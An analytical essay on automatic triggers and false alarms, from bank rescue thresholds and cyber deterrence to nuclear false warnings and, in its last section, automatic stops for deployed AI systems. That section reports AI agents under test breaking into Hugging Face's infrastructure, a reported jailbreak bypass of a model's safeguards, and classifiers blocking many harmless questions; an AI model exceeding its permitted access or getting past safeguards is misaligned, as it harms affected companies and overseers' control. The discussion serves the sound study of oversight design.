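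Switching off the automation can be the right decision. In the invented system, stopping on every alarm is worse than never stopping, so an operator who can only turn the automation on or off should turn it off. But the operator then loses the benefit of a stricter cutoff. Designers should offer an adjustable cutoff, or at least consider how many operators will leave the automation on. The two-out-of-three rule gains 82,000 units per million sessions, and the two-out-of-two rule gains 76,000. If the extra wrongful stops under two-out-of-three led one operator in ten to disable it, two-out-of-two would do better overall.

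### More signals, secret thresholds and random ones

Several remedies give the rule-maker information that the trigger hasn't distorted. Bond and colleagues show that supervisors who rely only on a bank's share price may intervene too much, while those who rely only on the price of its debt may intervene too little. Watching both prices can prevent some of these mistakes, but only if the supervisor's own information is already fairly good. Publishing the supervisor's assessment before trading has a similar benefit, though banks may then give inspectors less access.

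A prediction market would help even a poorly informed supervisor. Traders would buy and sell a security that pays 1 if the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise. If a bank's price is 110 and this security trades at 1, the bank is worth 90 and traders expect a rescue. If the security trades at 0, the bank is worth 110. The market needs enough active traders, and outsiders must be able to verify whether the supervisor intervened.

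A second condition can also make a trigger harder to set off by accident or manipulation. McDonald (2011), in *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger*, analyses debt that converts only if the bank's share price and an index of financial institutions are both low. Somebody who pushed down one bank's share price couldn't force a conversion while the index remained high. But the debt also wouldn't convert if a bank got into trouble alone.

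Another approach is to hide the threshold or choose it at random. Suppose the supervisor in the rescue example acts below some price that traders believe is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 120. A bank's price is then its value plus 20 times the probability of a rescue at that price. For a bank worth 90 this gives 105, since traders see a 75% chance that the threshold is higher. The possible arrangements compare as follows:

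| Threshold | Bank worth 90 | Bank worth 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 100 | No consistent price | Price 110, no rescue |
| Drawn at random each time from 100 to 120 | Price 105, rescued 75% of the time | Price 115, rescued 25% of the time |
| Secretly fixed at 110 | Price 105, always rescued | Price 115, never rescued |

Random thresholds make the price informative again, but the supervisor sometimes rescues the wrong bank. The supervisor must also commit to following the threshold drawn. A price of 105 now reveals that the bank is worth 90, so the supervisor will want to rescue it whatever the threshold. If traders expect that, the price stops being informative. Bond and colleagues prove that no commitment based on a single price can avoid mistakes altogether.

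With a secret threshold, the supervisor makes the right decision every time, but only while the threshold stays secret. Traders who see a rescue at 105 and a refusal at 115 can infer that the threshold is between those prices. Once they know it is between 109 and 111, all banks worth between 89 and 111 trade at prices in that range, and small random price movements determine which of them the supervisor rescues. Secrecy therefore suits a rule that is rarely triggered, or one whose owner can keep changing the threshold.

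Keeping a trigger secret also causes problems. Banks can't be sure they hold enough capital if the requirement is hidden. Traders who know that a halt comes after a 7% fall have little to fear from a 3% fall, but if the trigger could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, they might start selling much earlier. If the threshold leaks, anyone who learns it can profit from it.

A secret threshold also weakens the commitment, since outsiders can't tell whether the rule-maker followed the rule or changed it when the alarm sounded. The rule-maker can partly solve this by publishing the response and the range in which the threshold lies, and leaving the exact threshold in a sealed record with an independent body. That body can open the record after each decision to check compliance, but the rule-maker then has to choose a new threshold.

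## Deterrence and retaliation on uncertain evidence

A state that threatens retaliation wants possible attackers to study its rule and change their plans, whereas a bank supervisor would prefer traders to ignore its rescue rule. If the threat works, the state doesn't have to carry it out. But the evidence of an attack can be wrong, so a state that means its threat may punish somebody who did nothing.

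### The deterrence condition

Suppose an attack gains the attacker g, and punishment costs the attacker k. Punishment follows an attack with probability s. Because the evidence is imperfect, it also follows with probability f when there was no attack. Attacking is then worth g − sk on average, and holding back is worth −fk, so the attacker holds back when

(s − f)k ≥ g.

Wrongful punishment therefore weakens deterrence, because people who expect punishment whatever they do have less to lose by attacking. With g at 10, two standards of evidence compare as follows:

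| Standard of evidence | s | f | Severity needed (k) | Average wrongful punishment per peaceful round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.02 | 17.2 | 0.34 |

The strict standard leaves twice as many attacks unpunished as the loose one, but punishment has to be only 3% more severe to deter, and wrongful punishment falls by nine tenths. At the lowest severity that deters, average wrongful punishment is g/(s/f − 1), which falls as s/f, the likelihood ratio of the evidence, rises. This ratio is 4 for the loose standard and 30 for the strict one.

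The strict standard needs the extra severity. If the harshest available punishment were 17, the strict standard would deter only attacks that gain up to 9.9, while the loose standard would still deter attacks that gain 10.

The break-even threshold for a single alarm can't justify any of these punishments. If the threat works perfectly, nobody attacks, so the base rate is zero and every alarm is false. Anyone deciding after the alarm would see this and do nothing. But if attackers expect that, s is zero and attacking is worthwhile. Deterrence on imperfect evidence thus requires a way to commit to punishments that will look unjustified after the alarm.

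### Punishment when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it can fall either because a firm secretly sells more or because demand is weak. The cartel can sustain itself with a trigger. If the price falls below a set level, every firm competes normally for a fixed time, and then they all restrict output again.

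Suppose each firm earns 10 a month while the cartel holds and 4 a month during a price war, and a firm that cheats earns an extra 5 that month. The price falls below the trigger in 10% of months if everyone complies and in 50% if one firm cheats. If firms care equally about all future months, a three-month price war costs each of them 13.8 relative to their average profit. Cheating makes a war 40 percentage points more likely, so the expected loss is 5.5, which exceeds the gain of 5. With a two-month war, the expected loss would be only 4, too little to deter cheating.

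When price wars last three months, no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every war. The firms still spend 3 months in every 13 fighting, and their average profit is 8.6 instead of 10. Each firm can work out that the others didn't cheat, but if they skipped the war for that reason, cheating would go unpunished.

The cartel doesn't need a machine or a court to enforce the punishment, because no firm gains by restricting output alone while the others compete. But a state that has promised to retaliate may be better off doing nothing, so it can't count on its own incentives to make it follow through.

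*green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes a 1992 passage in which the economist David Pearce explains why the best schemes of this kind punish severely on strong evidence. Punishing more mildly on a wider range of signals is generally less efficient, because the wider range separates good from bad behaviour less well. The table of two standards illustrates this. But the argument assumes that everyone knows the error rates. If the strict standard's false-positive rate, f, were really 0.2, a punishment of 17.2 would no longer deter, and innocent people would suffer ten times as much punishment as planned.

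### Patience in a noisy game

Retaliation can also provoke more retaliation, which economists study with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives up something so that the other gains more, and a player who defects gives up nothing and provides no gain to the other. Under a well-known strategy called tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If players sometimes make the wrong move by accident, one mistaken defection sets off a string of reprisals. Two tit-for-tat players then cooperate only half the time in the long run, however rare the errors are.

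One remedy is generosity, or forgiving some defections at random. This ends the string of reprisals but reduces rightful and wrongful punishment in the same proportion, so it doesn't improve the evidence. Another is leniency, or waiting for a second defection. If one move in eight goes wrong, a player who intends to cooperate appears to defect 12.5% of the time, but does so twice in a row only 1.6% of the time. For a player who always intends to defect, the figures are 87.5% and 77%. Waiting for two defections therefore raises the likelihood ratio from 7 to 49, much as requiring two alarms to agree did for the invented system.

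In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how 384 people recruited at Harvard played this game. They told participants that each pairing would continue after any round with probability 7/8. In the main games, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. Cooperating gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what it cost the player.

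Suppose a player's partner uses tit-for-tat. Allowing for errors and the chance that the pairing ends, each unit the player spends on cooperating returns 0.656 times the ratio of benefit to cost. At a ratio of 1.5 the return is 0.98, so cooperating is slightly worse than defecting. At a ratio of 4 the return is 2.6, so cooperating would still be better even if the partner forgave up to 62% of defections.

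Fudenberg and colleagues found that people cooperated 32% of the time at the lowest ratio and 49% to 61% at the others. At those higher ratios, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation could be an equilibrium. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one later attempt to reproduce the study, which succeeded.

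These results support patience when the losses are small and both sides can resume cooperation. Players lost only cents from a mistaken defection and knew the exact error rate. Some players tried to exploit patience. A player who defects every other round will appear to defect twice in a row only about 11% of the time, so an opponent who waits for two defections in a row before retaliating will rarely punish them.

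### When the attacker's identity is uncertain

In the prisoner's dilemma, only the other player can be to blame for a defection, but someone who discovers a suspected cyberattack may not know who did it, or even whether it was an attack. In 1998 the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi and attributed them to Iraq. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

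*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), which recounts this case, models a defender facing several possible attackers. In each round, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. Three kinds of error are possible: a false alarm, a failure to detect an attack, and blaming the wrong attacker.

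The target of retaliation loses 1 unit. The defender gains y if the target is guilty and loses 1 − y if the target is innocent, so it retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75% sure. An attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation, which is the deterrence condition with k = 1.

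Aggression by one attacker encourages the others. Suppose two states, A and B, attack equally often, and an intrusion has features four times as likely in B's attacks as in A's. The defender is 80% sure that B is guilty and retaliates. If A doubles its attacks, the same features make B only 67% likely to be guilty, which is too low for the defender to retaliate, so B can attack more freely. A defender that concentrates on its most aggressive enemy may therefore fail to deter even that enemy, because other states attack more and draw suspicion away from it. This process doesn't continue forever, because suspicion depends on how often the attackers strike relative to one another, and the model has only one equilibrium.

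### Better detection, weaker deterrence

Baliga and colleagues give an example, with made-up numbers, in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran has to be more than 75% sure before it retaliates. Its detector misses a third of Israeli attacks and gives an "Israeli" signal for the rest. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go undetected, look Israeli or look Saudi. The detector then improves and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi:

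| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks missed | One third | None |
| Probability that an "Israeli" signal is right | 76% | 67% |
| Probability that a "Saudi" signal is right | 100% | 50% |
| Share of opportunities Israel uses | 80% | 100% |
| Share of opportunities Saudi Arabia uses | 50% | 100% |

With the new detector, Iran can no longer trust the Saudi signal, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity, so more of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Israel too, and better detection has removed deterrence altogether.

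Even evidence that is never wrong can lead to more attacks. In one example, a single attacker gains a third of a unit from attacking. An alarm sounds after three quarters of attacks and a quarter of peaceful rounds, and the defender retaliates if guilt is more likely than not. The attacker strikes in 25% of rounds. The defender then learns to recognize a piece of code that proves guilt, but finds it after only a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence, so the defender usually ignores it, and the attack rate rises to 33%.

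Other improvements always help in this model. Reducing false alarms makes every alarm more convincing and gives attackers more to lose. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can identify the newly detected attackers, or if detection has no effect on identification. Anyone buying a better detector should therefore ask both how many more attacks it will find and whether it will make the defender more willing to act against the guilty.

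### The best commitment

If the defender can commit to a rule in advance, every attacker attacks less often or equally often. The best rule requires more retaliation after some signals than the defender would otherwise choose, but it may require less after others.

Another example from Baliga and colleagues shows why. An attacker has an opportunity to attack in half of all rounds, and its gain is equally likely to be a quarter of a unit or a full unit. The weak signal is equally likely with and without an attack, while the strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one. The defender's willingness to retaliate also varies.

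| | After the weak signal | After the strong signal | Attacker with the smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Retaliates half the time | Retaliates half the time | Attacks |
| Best commitment | Never retaliates | Retaliates three quarters of the time | Holds back |

Without commitment, attacks are so common that there is a 50% chance of guilt even after the weak signal, and a defender who is willing enough to retaliate will do so. The commitment deters some attacks, which makes the weak signal more likely to be a false alarm. Retaliating after it would punish the innocent without deterring anyone, because attacking doesn't make that signal more likely.

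*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a shorter essay for policymakers by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends committing to firm retaliation after clearly attributable attacks and to restraint after ambiguous ones. This counts against proposals to hold a government responsible for every attack that comes from its territory. The essay also recommends concentrating on attackers that are easiest to deter because they are easy to identify or have a lot to lose, even if others attack more.

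In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use the milder weapon instead of the stronger one. This conflicts with the case for a ladder of responses in the invented system, where a mild response was useful because it directly averted much of the harm. In deterrence, a mild response may also reduce the fear that prevents attacks.

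The model ends with the defender's retaliation. In the essay's hypothetical scenario, the United States wrongly blames China for an Iranian intrusion. China could then attack Washington's electricity grid, and the United States could follow with a missile strike. If an innocent target can hit back, wrongful retaliation does more damage than the model assumes. This strengthens the case for restraint after weak signals but makes the advice about destructive weapons harder to accept.

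### Provoked alarms and attacks below the threshold

An opponent who understands a retaliation rule can also set it off deliberately. American officials said that Russia's military intelligence agency attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues show that the most attractive states to imitate are those that attack often and are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to them is the most convincing.

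False triggers can help an attacker even if the defender never retaliates against the wrong state. Under the strict standard at the start of this section, s was 0.6 and f was 0.02. If an opponent can fake enough incidents to raise f to 0.2, the severity needed to deter rises from 17.2 to 25, and average wrongful punishment rises from 0.34 to 5. The defender may then ignore more alarms, as the opponent intends.

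Defenders can also send misleading signals. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that signals its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria signaling deters the attacker, but in another the defender benefits by luring the attacker into attacking more.

A cautious attacker can instead stay below the trigger. Suppose a small intrusion gains the attacker 3 and raises the chance of punishment by only 5 percentage points. Deterring it would take a punishment of 60, far harsher than the 17.2 that deters a large attack. If the rule ignores small intrusions, no punishment is severe enough to deter them, and an attacker can make ten for a gain of 30. Schelling called this salami tactics, because the attacker takes what it wants one thin slice at a time.

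A rule can respond to the total of many small attacks, much as CUSUM adds up weak evidence, instead of judging each attack separately. The defender can also keep the threshold vague so that attackers leave a margin below it. But vagueness makes it easier for the defender to excuse inaction, and an attacker who misjudges the threshold may start a conflict that neither side wanted.

### Tripwire troops and doomsday machines

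Nuclear retaliation is so severe that even a small chance of it can deter an attack. If an attacker gains 10 from attacking and loses 10,000 if the other side retaliates, the attack isn't worthwhile if it raises the chance of retaliation by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is part of the logic of the small garrisons described earlier, such as the American troops in West Berlin. Their deaths would not force a president to launch missiles, but might make a launch likely enough that an invasion wasn't worth the risk.

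The garrison is also a trigger with few false positives. An army rarely kills thousands of foreign soldiers by accident, and a false report of such an attack would be noticed. The garrison's weakness is that the government may decide not to retaliate.

A doomsday machine removes that weakness. In 1960, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described one, a computer that would destroy all human life if it detected a sufficiently serious Soviet attack. No leader could lose their nerve, so s would be close to 1. But a single false positive would kill everyone, and nobody could limit the response to fit the offence. Kahn used the machine to show that making a threat more certain and more terrible doesn't always make it better.

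In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that retaliates automatically but hasn't yet announced it when an American general orders an attack. A secret commitment can't deter an attack, so it carries the full risk of false positives without the benefit meant to justify it.

### Launch on warning

Land-based missiles sit in silos whose locations an enemy knows. Launching on warning means firing them after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States added such an option, called launch under attack, to its nuclear planning in the late 1970s.

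Missile warnings leave very little time for a decision. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles. An older radar system for detecting launches from submarines gave three to seven minutes.

The break-even formula sets a very high threshold for such a launch. Firing back doesn't stop the incoming warheads, so L is only the value of being able to use missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. F is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. If F is 20 times L, the probability of a real attack has to be above 95% to justify launching. Missiles on submarines, which an enemy can't easily find, reduce L further because a country can still retaliate after losing its silos.

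Supporters of launch on warning can reply that its main purpose is to deter. An enemy that expects to find empty silos has less reason to strike first. The argument is strongest for a country whose other forces might not survive an attack. If a country's submarines already make retaliation almost certain, launch on warning adds little to s while raising f.

William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected to the option in an autumn 1979 memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. He wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, and that the planned launch would hit "empty Soviet silos".

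The base rate of attacks matters here too. Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once a year and a real surprise attack once in a thousand years. Only about one convincing alarm in a thousand would then be real. Now suppose leaders are in a month-long crisis and estimate a 10% chance of attack during it. The probability of a false alarm in that month is about 8%, so the same warning would be real about 55% of the time. Leaders would have good reason to take it much more seriously, even though the detector was no more reliable.

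### Four false alarms

The best-known false warnings came from both sides of the Cold War:

| Date | What went wrong | How far the response went | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | Software simulating a Soviet attack fed false data into live American displays | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Sensors reported no missiles |
| June 3, 1980 | An American computer put 2s in place of zeros in messages counting enemy missiles | Bomber crews started their engines, and a command post in the Pacific took off | Sensors reported nothing unusual |
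| June 6, 1980 | The same fault recurred | Some bomber crews started their engines | Sensors reported nothing unusual |
| September 26, 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American launches | The warning centre received a report of five missiles | The duty officer judged the report false |

The false missile warning of 1979 was especially convincing. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the warning didn't look like a local fault because it appeared at more than one command centre. But the displays all received data from the same computers, so their agreement was no evidence that the attack was real. Only the sensors provided an independent check.

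Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was within a minute of calling the president when an aide reported that other systems showed no attack. Gates got the story from Brzezinski, and its missile counts, first 250 and then 2,200, don't match the 1,400 on the screens. His account is therefore weaker evidence than the records of which aircraft took off.

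The Pentagon blamed the June 1980 alarms on a faulty 46-cent chip. But Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that engineers couldn't make the suspected chip fail again, and the commander of the warning centre said the exact 1979 failure couldn't be reproduced either. Odom's White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the second June alarm didn't reach the level at which officers held a threat assessment conference, a telephone call to judge whether the country was in danger. Some bomber crews nevertheless started their engines.

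Correct detections also led to alarms. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes how a radar in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile on October 3, 1979. In March 1980, sensors detected real Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands, in the north Pacific. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the launches weren't unusual, but that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Both incidents led to threat assessment conferences.

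In the Soviet alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction without proof that the satellites were wrong. He later said that he doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He couldn't have launched missiles himself, but his report kept his superiors from having to decide within minutes how to respond to an apparent attack.

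These cases support requiring independent sensors at least as strongly as they support requiring a human decision. A rule that required both satellites and ground radar to detect an attack would have rejected all four alarms, but its designers would have had to choose the right sources in advance. If they had counted two command centres' displays as independent in 1979, an automatic rule would have treated one fault as two confirmations. People often cite the cases as proof that a human must make the decision, and Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent irreversible action after a future false alarm. Petrov could also use his knowledge of what a real attack would probably look like, which the satellites' software didn't take into account.

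Responding to a false alarm can also set off an alarm on the other side. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, a Pentagon official wouldn't rule out a chain reaction. Starting bomber engines is a reversible precaution if nobody else sees it, but it becomes evidence of an attack if an enemy's warning system detects it.

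### How likely is an inadvertent war?

Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, calls the 1979 incident one of the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, argues that a Senate report from the time refutes the claim that such warnings nearly led to war. Huessy is defending land-based missiles against critics who want to remove them, but his argument has some merit because American officers checked the sensors each time and called off the response.

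The political scientist Scott Sagan finds the same record less reassuring. As the National Security Archive summarizes his argument, the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. He also thinks officials learned too little because they blamed a chip or a tape instead of the system's design.

Four alarms without a war are too few to settle this disagreement. Even if each alarm had a 50% chance of leading to war, all four would end peacefully about one time in 16. The record therefore rules out only very high probabilities, and most of the alarms happened in calm periods.

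*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the annual probability of inadvertent war by multiplying together how often false alarms occur, how often they get through each stage of checking, and how likely leaders are to launch in response. Even a small annual probability matters, since a risk of 1% a year, for example, would add up to nearly 10% over ten years.

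Any figure from this method is very uncertain because nobody has data on the last step. No leader is known to have believed a false alarm and then had to decide whether to launch. The method is still useful for comparing remedies, since halving the rate of serious false alarms would roughly halve the risk whatever the true figure is.

### Perimeter and the case for automation

The strongest argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that an attack could kill the people who would order it. Soviet leaders feared such an attack in the 1980s and developed a system called Perimeter. According to the National Security Archive, it could launch a semi-automatic strike under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos.

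Perimeter could in principle reduce the danger of false alarms, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Its conditions were also stricter than a warning on a screen, since they included nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than missile launches. In terms of the deterrence condition, Perimeter kept s high without the f of a launch on warning.

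An accidental explosion or an attack by a third country might also cut communications, so two of Perimeter's conditions could hold even though the United States had done nothing. The officers in the bunker would have had little information to distinguish this from an American attack. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system put launch orders in so few hands "with so much automation". Perimeter could steady Soviet leaders, but it could hardly deter American ones because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

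The speed of automated retaliation is less valuable to a country whose leaders and weapons are likely to survive a first strike, because that country can wait for explosions to confirm an attack and still retaliate. Retaliation also has no equivalent to provisionally stopping a computer session, because a missile in flight can't be called back while somebody checks the alarm.

On November 16, 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it didn't define human control or provide a way to check compliance. Biden has since left office, so the statement's force depends on whether each government still wants to follow it.

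The wording also allows a great deal of automation. Perimeter arguably satisfied it, since officers took the last step. The wording covers the decision but not the warning behind it. In 1979, humans were in control throughout, but a computer displayed a false warning of incoming missiles.

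## Automatic stops for AI systems in operation

Companies already use software to interrupt the AI systems they run. The mildest interruption is to send a single request to a weaker model. Stronger ones are to pause a session or cancel the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that let an AI agent use other services. The strongest is to withdraw a model from all its users, as happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

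### Sending a request to a weaker model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations working on cyber defence. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a classifier flags a request, software passes it to an older and less capable model, which at first was Claude Opus 4.8.

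This response has a small F because somebody with a harmless request still gets an answer. It can therefore be used on much weaker evidence than a full stop, and Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the company's early data showed these "fallbacks" in fewer than 5% of sessions. This trigger rate is nearly equal to the false positive rate when danger is rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, as in the invented system, and the classifiers divert 5% of all sessions, including every harmful one, only one diversion in 500 is correct. Diverting is still worthwhile if the loss averted in a harmful session is at least 499 times as large as the inconvenience to a harmless user.

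Block rates differ widely between subjects. In a small, unreviewed test, seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 per subject, and the classifiers blocked 43 (36%). They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The pattern fits what Anthropic intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

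In August 2026 a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from a better detector and how much from a higher cutoff. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards in the next version intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session. Part of that reduction comes from a narrower definition of danger. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still not to write code that exploits them.

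Diversions can also mislead people who don't notice them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A tester could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Two days after the release, Anthropic began telling users when a prompt was diverted.

### Pausing a session or cancelling access

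An agent may do harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable, so a monitor that checks requests one at a time can miss the harm. Perez cites a test in which a monitor of whole sequences detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That would leave time to pause the session and ask a person. Before using such a monitor as a trigger, a company would also need to know its false positive rate on ordinary sessions. Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands by Anthropic's count.

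Cancelling credentials, by contrast, doesn't depend on the model. A language model only produces output, and a separate program turns that output into actions, for example by sending an email from an account it controls. Perez points out that whoever controls the program or the account can cut off the agent, whatever the model produces. He distinguishes this hard stop from a soft stop, which reduces the agent's permissions or access to tools. A hard stop is more reliable but can have a larger F, since an agent that loses access while moving a company's records may leave them half moved.

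The organization with the best evidence of harm may control only part of the system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing who was running the agents. OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later.

The responses now in use compare as follows:

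| Response | Signal | Who or what triggers it | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a request | A classifier flags its content | Software | Under 5% of sessions diverted; 36% of harmless questions blocked in one small test |
| Pause a session | Several blocked commands | Software, after which the user decides | 0.4% of harmless commands blocked |
| Cancel credentials | Signs of intrusion or misuse | Whoever controls the account | None known |
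| Withdraw a model | A report that someone has bypassed its safeguards | A government order, in the case of Fable 5 | Too few cases to count |

Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agent systems that found 25 developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and most had said almost nothing about how to stop their agents.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The order to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive, and the order covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The department's letter gave no details of the danger.

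The order stopped the service for everyone because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. Blocking whole countries wouldn't have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. The company's other models remained available.

According to the Amazon report, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities it found. On June 12 Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report, and said that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight less capable models, and all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

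On June 18, members of Congress from both parties asked for the order's legal basis (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). On June 26, the government restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of approved US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, with cloud providers to follow.

By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

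Users lost access to the model for 19 days, and Anthropic did not quantify the loss in either of its statements. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI complied under protest, according to Perez, although the request was based only on voluntary agreements.

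### Judging the decision

The government never published its reasoning, but there is a serious case for what it did. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. A working bypass could have been the first sign of a larger flaw in them, and nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the tasks in the report were easy, but it doesn't prove that the same technique would fail on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's special abilities, but it had an interest in getting its product restored.

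Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, that it had said so when it released the model, and that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow bypass justified a recall.

This amounts to a claim that the alarm had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the safeguards had a serious hole, and that somebody would report a narrow bypass 95% of the time if they did and 80% of the time if they didn't. A report then raises the probability of a serious hole only from 1% to 1.2%. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be much stronger evidence. If somebody would report one half the time when there was a serious hole and one time in 200 when there wasn't, a report would raise the probability to about 50%.

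If the government found 1.2% intolerable, it should therefore have objected to the release at 1%. It had helped to test the safeguards before the release. This argument fails if officials knew something they haven't disclosed. But on the public evidence, they learned little from the Amazon report that they couldn't already have expected.

The length of the stop matters as much as the strength of the signal. Suppose 200 million people each lost 10 cents' worth a day by using an older model, and a stop would avert $10 billion of damage if the danger was real:

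| Length of the stop | Loss if there was no danger | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $20 million | 0.2% |
| 19 days | $380 million | 3.7% |

The figures are invented, and the first row assumes that a day is enough to find out whether the danger is real. Even so, the order is easier to defend as a short provisional stop than as the long one it became. Anthropic said on the first evening that other models could do the same things. Government testers could probably have checked this claim within days, but nobody had agreed on what result would end the stop.

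The response was also poorly matched to the danger. An American attacker could use a bypass as easily as a foreign attacker could, and nearly all the foreigners who lost access had no interest in using one. A broader filter on cybersecurity requests, like the one already in place for biology, might have reduced the risk while Anthropic worked on a precise one. But officials may reasonably have doubted a filter that somebody had just bypassed.

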